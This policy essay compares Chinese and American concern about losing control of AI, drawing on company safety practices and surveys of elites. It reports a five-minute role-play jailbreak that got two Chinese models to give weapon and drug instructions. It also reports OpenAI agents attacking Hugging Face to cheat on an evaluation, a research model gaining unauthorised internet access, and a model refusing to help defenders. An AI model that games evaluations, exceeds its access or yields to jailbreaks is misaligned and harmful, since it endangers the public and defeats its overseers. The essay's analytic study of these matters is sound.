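The safeguards that Chinese companies do have were easy to defeat in late 2025. Alex Colville and colleagues at the China Media Project used a role-playing trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, and DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave them instructions for making explosives, a biological weapon and fentanyl. This took about five minutes, whereas British government testers have needed up to seven hours to break some other models. OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after a single attempt. DeepSeek had reported in its technical papers that people could trick its model up to three times as often as equivalent ones, but said that an additional control system dealt with the problem. Colville's team used DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running.

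These results concern misuse, but a company that hasn't fixed a three-year-old trick is unlikely to be carefully testing for deception. They also show where pressure from officials was weak. Testing whether the same trick gets a Chinese chatbot to discuss forbidden political subjects as easily would show how hard companies work on the dangers that officials care about most.

The findings may not hold for newer models. Misuse is the danger that customers and governments complain about, and in May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against it were improving across the leading models it monitors, which come from several countries. It also reported that safety against loss of control was stagnating.

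### What the companies have published since

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the delay was needed, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release.

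The delay was only two weeks, and Z.ai had other reasons for it. Warning that a model is too good at hacking also advertises the model, and Z.ai could use the publicity, since an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence described its finances as completely unsustainable. Officials had also talked to Z.ai that summer about limiting foreign access to its best models, so it had reason to look responsible. The remedy was also temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai could not take back the weights once it had published them.

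Z.ai had released its previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June with no comparable delay. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but finished the assessment on 8 July, when people had been downloading the model for three weeks. In Tech Policy Press, Graham Webster concludes that Chinese officials did not see the open release of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They had some reason for this view. Kristy Loke notes in the Asia Society collection that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, an American model refused to help with the defence, and the defenders used GLM-5.2 instead.

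Later work by Chinese companies comes a little closer to addressing loss of control. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance, Moonshot's curbs on Kimi's hacking, and DeepSeek's methods for reducing "reward hacking" by agents, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, so reducing reward hacking helps with one of the causes of loss of control. DeepSeek would want to do this anyway, because customers won't want a coding agent that cheats.

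Zhu Yibo, who co-founded the Chinese start-up StepFun, has gone further in public by signing the statement that scientists issued in Shanghai in July 2025. The statement warns that some AI systems are already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

### Too few chips, or too little published

Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they lack the computing power to do more testing, and they blamed American export controls. Hajdari (2026) likewise reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that, according to observers, many Chinese laboratories lack the resources for extensive safety training and have concentrated on making their models more capable. The shortage is real. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and engineers lose time adapting models to them. The best Chinese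 models still depend largely on Nvidia chips in other countries, which the American rule of November 2026 would make harder to rent.

Scarce chips explain some of the gaps much better than others. It takes computing power to train a model to refuse dangerous requests however users try to trick it, and to run thousands of agents to see whether any misbehave. But a few employees could write a safety framework without any chips, and answering a survey takes even less work. A laboratory with a tenth of OpenAI's chips could also spend the same share of them on safety. The Chinese laboratories had enough chips to train models that nearly match the American ones, so they chose which work to cut.

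Safety work that companies don't publish is harder to rule out. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A Chinese company has little to gain from announcing that its model deceives testers, and doing so might attract a regulator's attention. When DeepSeek published an unflattering figure about its own model, critics quoted it. Companies may also share results privately with the industry ministry's researchers, who collect accounts of their safety practices.

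Still, Graylin reports no hint of such work from the laboratory heads he met. He also found that Chinese laboratories tend to define artificial general intelligence, the goal of many AI companies, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and see it as one aim among several. People who think of it that way are less likely to worry that AI will rival humanity. The simplest explanation for the lack of such work is therefore that most of these companies aren't very afraid of losing control of AI.

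### American companies slow down, a little

American companies have said and done much more about loss of control than Chinese companies, but they have also broken promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, and some gave their competitors' behaviour as a reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported the retreat. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said they would support a pause, but only if well-funded laboratories in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time.

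The attack on Hugging Face increased concern about AI's risks. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to help slow the industry, Hajdari reports. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks, and one of the company's top safety researchers put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%, according to ABC News. Dario Amodei then announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would also scale back some of its work.

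OpenAI later stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet that it shouldn't have had, the company explained in November. The pause lasted about as long as Z.ai's delay, but it is much better evidence of a fear of losing control, because OpenAI was responding to what its own model had done, while Z.ai was keeping strangers from misusing a finished model.

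The American slowdowns have been modest too. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days. China is the main reason the companies give for not doing more. When Amodei announced the September slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure from American rivals should justify recklessness, but he did not extend this to pressure from China.

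No leading Chinese laboratory has announced that it is slowing the training of a model for safety reasons. A Chinese manager could reasonably argue that a six-week delay would hurt a laboratory that is several months behind much more than it would hurt the leading company.

The American slowdowns are evidence of what executives and engineers fear, but they are little evidence of what Trump fears. He heard the same people's warnings and called the danger a hoax. Chinese companies are calmer about the risk, which probably affects what China's leadership hears. Xi's advisers on loss of control are mostly professors, and when officials ask the industry whether the professors are right, they are likely to get a less worried answer than Anthropic would give.

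## What surveys of Chinese and American elites show

No known survey has asked the Politburo or Trump's cabinet about AI. Existing surveys cover the people around leaders: current and former officials, congressional aides, executives, scholars and, in China, students who may one day hold office. Their answers give some idea of the advice leaders are likely to hear. Surveys have an advantage over speeches because most respondents answer anonymously and gain little by posturing. If talk of AI danger were mostly for show, anonymous answers should express less worry than public statements.

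### American officials

Only one survey asks people in the American government directly about loss of control. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 111 people answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

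The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. But when respondents ranked the threats from AI to national security, 72% put hostile misuse, such as AI-made biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. "Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems," which describes people slowly giving up control more than AI escaping it, tied for third at 39%.

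"Outside human control" could cover anything from a runaway agent that an engineer stops after an hour to the end of civilisation. Other answers suggest that most of the officials surveyed meant something nearer the mild end. Although 87% gave at least a 10% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, only 26% gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people by 2050. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

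The people presenting the survey sometimes made its results sound more alarming than they were. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Tkeshelashvili told the launch event respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33%, so the typical respondent thought it probably wouldn't. The foreword says a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority was 34 of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions (61%), or fewer than a third of the full sample.

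The sample is also a problem. The organisers, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Washington think tank, invited 350 people through their professional networks, and 111 replied. Of those, 85% work on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution on AI, supported the project. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. If, hypothetically, half of those invited were worried, and 80 of them replied along with 31 of the others, worried people would make up 72% of the sample. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they probably over-represent people who think AI is an important issue. They offered $150 for a completed questionnaire, which may have drawn in a few people who don't think so.

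Still, the survey counts against the idea that worry in Washington is only for show, since the respondents had no audience and were more worried than the president sounds. The survey ended just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the same people might report more worry now.

Other American surveys reach more officials but ask about topics other than losing control of AI. Hawkins's *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of the 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff surveyed by Penta Group, a consultancy, said AI informs their views on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) found that 57% of congressional aides prefer a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules to a single set of federal rules. An aide could hold that view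 out of fear of rogue AI or out of respect for states' rights. For *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal asked foreign-policy experts who would have the most advanced AI by 2035 and who would govern it. The experts disagreed about almost everything, but they agreed that nobody is ready to govern the AI that could be coming.

The survey with the best sampling covered much less powerful people. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on random samples of elected officials from counties, towns and townships, with 524 responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Across the two years, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% more misinformation, but none of the questions about AI's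 effects covered systems escaping control.

Democrats and Republicans in that survey expected similar harms from AI but disagreed about regulating it. If the same is true in Congress, a Republican's vote against an AI bill is weak evidence of whether that member fears those harms.

### Chinese scholars and students

No comparable survey of Chinese officials is publicly known. The most relevant Chinese survey, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), collected 1,032 answers from a mixture of AI specialists and other people between May and July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It defined "strong AI" as AI that at least matches people in everything. Zeng Yi, the scientist who co-wrote it, later warned the UN Security Council about extinction.

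About 68% of respondents said strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77% said people should develop it anyway. Among the 63 who held honours from China's leading AI societies, the figures were 72% and 79%. When respondents described the risks in their own words, they mentioned uncontrollability most often. This is the best survey evidence that educated Chinese people worried about losing control of AI before leaders talked about it much.

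The survey doesn't show how worried respondents were. They were asked whether strong AI poses an existential risk, and someone who sees a 1% chance of disaster could answer yes, as could someone who sees a 90% chance. Nearly 69% also thought that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with people. The most popular guess for its arrival was 2050, so many respondents probably had in mind a danger to their children.

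The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, ran another survey within days of the 2023 pause letter. In its *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), 27% of 566 respondents supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause work on all large models. About 31% were opposed and 30% thought a pause would have no effect. Some supporters gave lack of control and the enslavement of humanity as reasons, alongside unemployment and misuse, but the centre didn't count how many gave each. Far more respondents, 91%, wanted compulsory ethics and safety rules for every large model used in services to society, which was close to what their government was already doing.

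A later survey found much less concern. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, in *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which train much of China's elite. Only 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. Asked to rank possible causes of human extinction, the students put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the dangers of AI, more students put existential risk first than any other danger except surveillance and loss of privacy.

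Chinese opinion probably did not fall from 68% to 17% in three years while AI improved so quickly. Zeng and Sun asked about an imaginary AI that could do everything, and recruited respondents partly by sharing a link on the messaging service WeChat, which probably attracted people interested in the subject. Corvino and Li asked about "machines with AI" and paid students a small sum to take part. Differences like these can easily be larger than any real difference between two countries.

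The Jamestown Foundation cites a survey dated 12 March 2023 as showing that most Chinese experts are negative about developing large language models, but the survey that Zeng and Sun published on that date was about strong AI, and most respondents wanted to develop it. The Jamestown article is more useful on the published complaints of Chinese academics and policy advisers, which are mostly about wasted investment, hype and lost jobs, and less often about runaway AI.

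### Where the questions match

The executive survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) doesn't allow a direct comparison of Chinese and American views because its results omit mainland China. Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 respondents in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to threaten their own country in the next two years. Americans ranked "adverse outcomes of artificial intelligence technologies" fourth, after a recession, declining health and misinformation. AI didn't make the top five in Hong Kong or Taiwan. The phrase "adverse outcomes" also covers mass layoffs, so even a result from mainland China would reveal little about fear of losing control.

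The World Economic Forum's separate survey of experts around the world provides little evidence about Chinese leaders, because only about 6% of its 1,302 respondents lived in Eastern Asia (roughly 80 people in a region that includes Japan and South Korea) and only 10% worked in government. The experts ranked adverse outcomes of AI 30th among risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. They see AI as mostly a problem for later, as does the Chinese academy that gave loss of control a "medium-low priority".

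A few questions do match closely enough to set side by side, though the people who answered them usually don't.

| Question | China | United States | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the largest AI systems for six months? | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against | Elite students, 2024; adults, 2023 |
| Rank of AI among causes of human extinction | Last | Last | Elite students, 2024; adults, 2023 |
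| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes | 74% yes | Elite students, 2024; local officials, 2023 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | 69% yes | 35% yes | The general public in both |

Only the last row compares similar groups, and they are members of the public rather than elites. Its figures come from a KPMG poll in 47 countries, which Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) contrasts with the louder American argument about AI. The Chinese public is not more favorable than the American public toward every use of AI. *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, an essay in the ChinAI newsletter, cites a study in which 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of facial recognition, against 30% of Americans.

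Americans favored a pause much more than Chinese students did, but the extinction row shows that both groups ranked AI last among the things that might wipe out humanity. Support for a pause is a poor measure of the fear of losing control, because people can also want to slow AI down over jobs, fake news or dislike of technology companies.

### What distorts the answers

Chinese respondents may not feel free to say what they think. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that the AI debate in China is quiet because the state controls it, not because people agree with the state. Censors have removed articles that asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, lost her social media account after criticising state surveillance. People can complain about scams and lost jobs, especially if they frame the issue as one of responsible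 governance, but there are no independent groups to turn these complaints into pressure.

This makes Chinese optimism about AI less convincing, but it affects some questions more than others. The students whom Corvino and Li surveyed had to supply their WeChat IDs to get paid, so they weren't fully anonymous. Large majorities gave the official answer to the two questions that had an obvious one, on regulation and on cooperation with the United States. But the same students chose surveillance as the most worrying danger of AI, which is bolder to say in China than that a machine might one day disobey. This suggests most of them weren't hiding a fear of rogue AI.

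Chinese respondents may now feel pressure to express worry about losing control of AI. If, as Logogram suggests, Chinese experts speak fairly freely until the party settles on a view, those who expressed worry in 2021 or 2024 were probably giving their own opinion. Since Xi's keynote in July 2026, worry has also been the approved answer. A Chinese survey today might therefore record much more fear than the students expressed, even if nobody had changed their mind.

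Translation can also distort the answers. Corvino and Li found that they couldn't translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI" instead. "Control" would be harder to translate. In 2022 the scientist Zhang Bo said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" of rudimentary ones. He meant that neural networks are hard to control because they are unreliable in ways their makers can't easily fix. He could truthfully have told a pollster that AI was already out of control without meaning that it was rebelling. An American general might give the same answer while thinking of an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends.

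*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Perhaps learning about the danger makes people worry, in which case calm officials may not have looked into it. Or perhaps worried people are more likely to read about it. Surveys that use a single worldwide average don't show how the countries differ. The largest survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, had 2,778 respondents, and Hatz and colleagues summarise the field as seeing a real chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

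### The survey nobody has run

A useful survey would ask the same questions in the same month to matching groups in both countries, such as deputy department heads in ministries, advisers on official expert committees and safety managers at AI companies. Organisers in each country would need to draw names at random from staff lists instead of asking people they know, and to report how many people refused.

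The survey questions should describe events and avoid the word "control". One could ask how likely it is that, within ten years, an AI system will ignore orders to stop and take the authorities more than a week to shut down. Another could ask how likely it is that criminals will use AI to black out a city, to separate loss of control from misuse. A third should involve a sacrifice, such as whether the respondent would delay their country's best model for six months if the other country did not. Someone who rates the first event as likely but refuses any delay may fear losing control but fear losing the race more.

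Pollsters can also protect people who fear giving the wrong answer. They give half the respondents a list of four worries, such as inflation or floods, and ask only how many they share. The other half get the same list plus "AI that people can't shut down". If the first group shares 1.8 worries on average and the second 2.1, then about 30% of the second group share the fifth worry, though no individual has admitted to it. The method needs a large sample. With 300 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 16 points. With a total of 2,060 respondents, as many as Penta Group reached in Washington, it would still be about 9 points.

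Repeating the survey after a serious incident would be especially informative in China. If an AI system escaped and officials' answers changed before Xi had commented, the change would probably reflect their own views.
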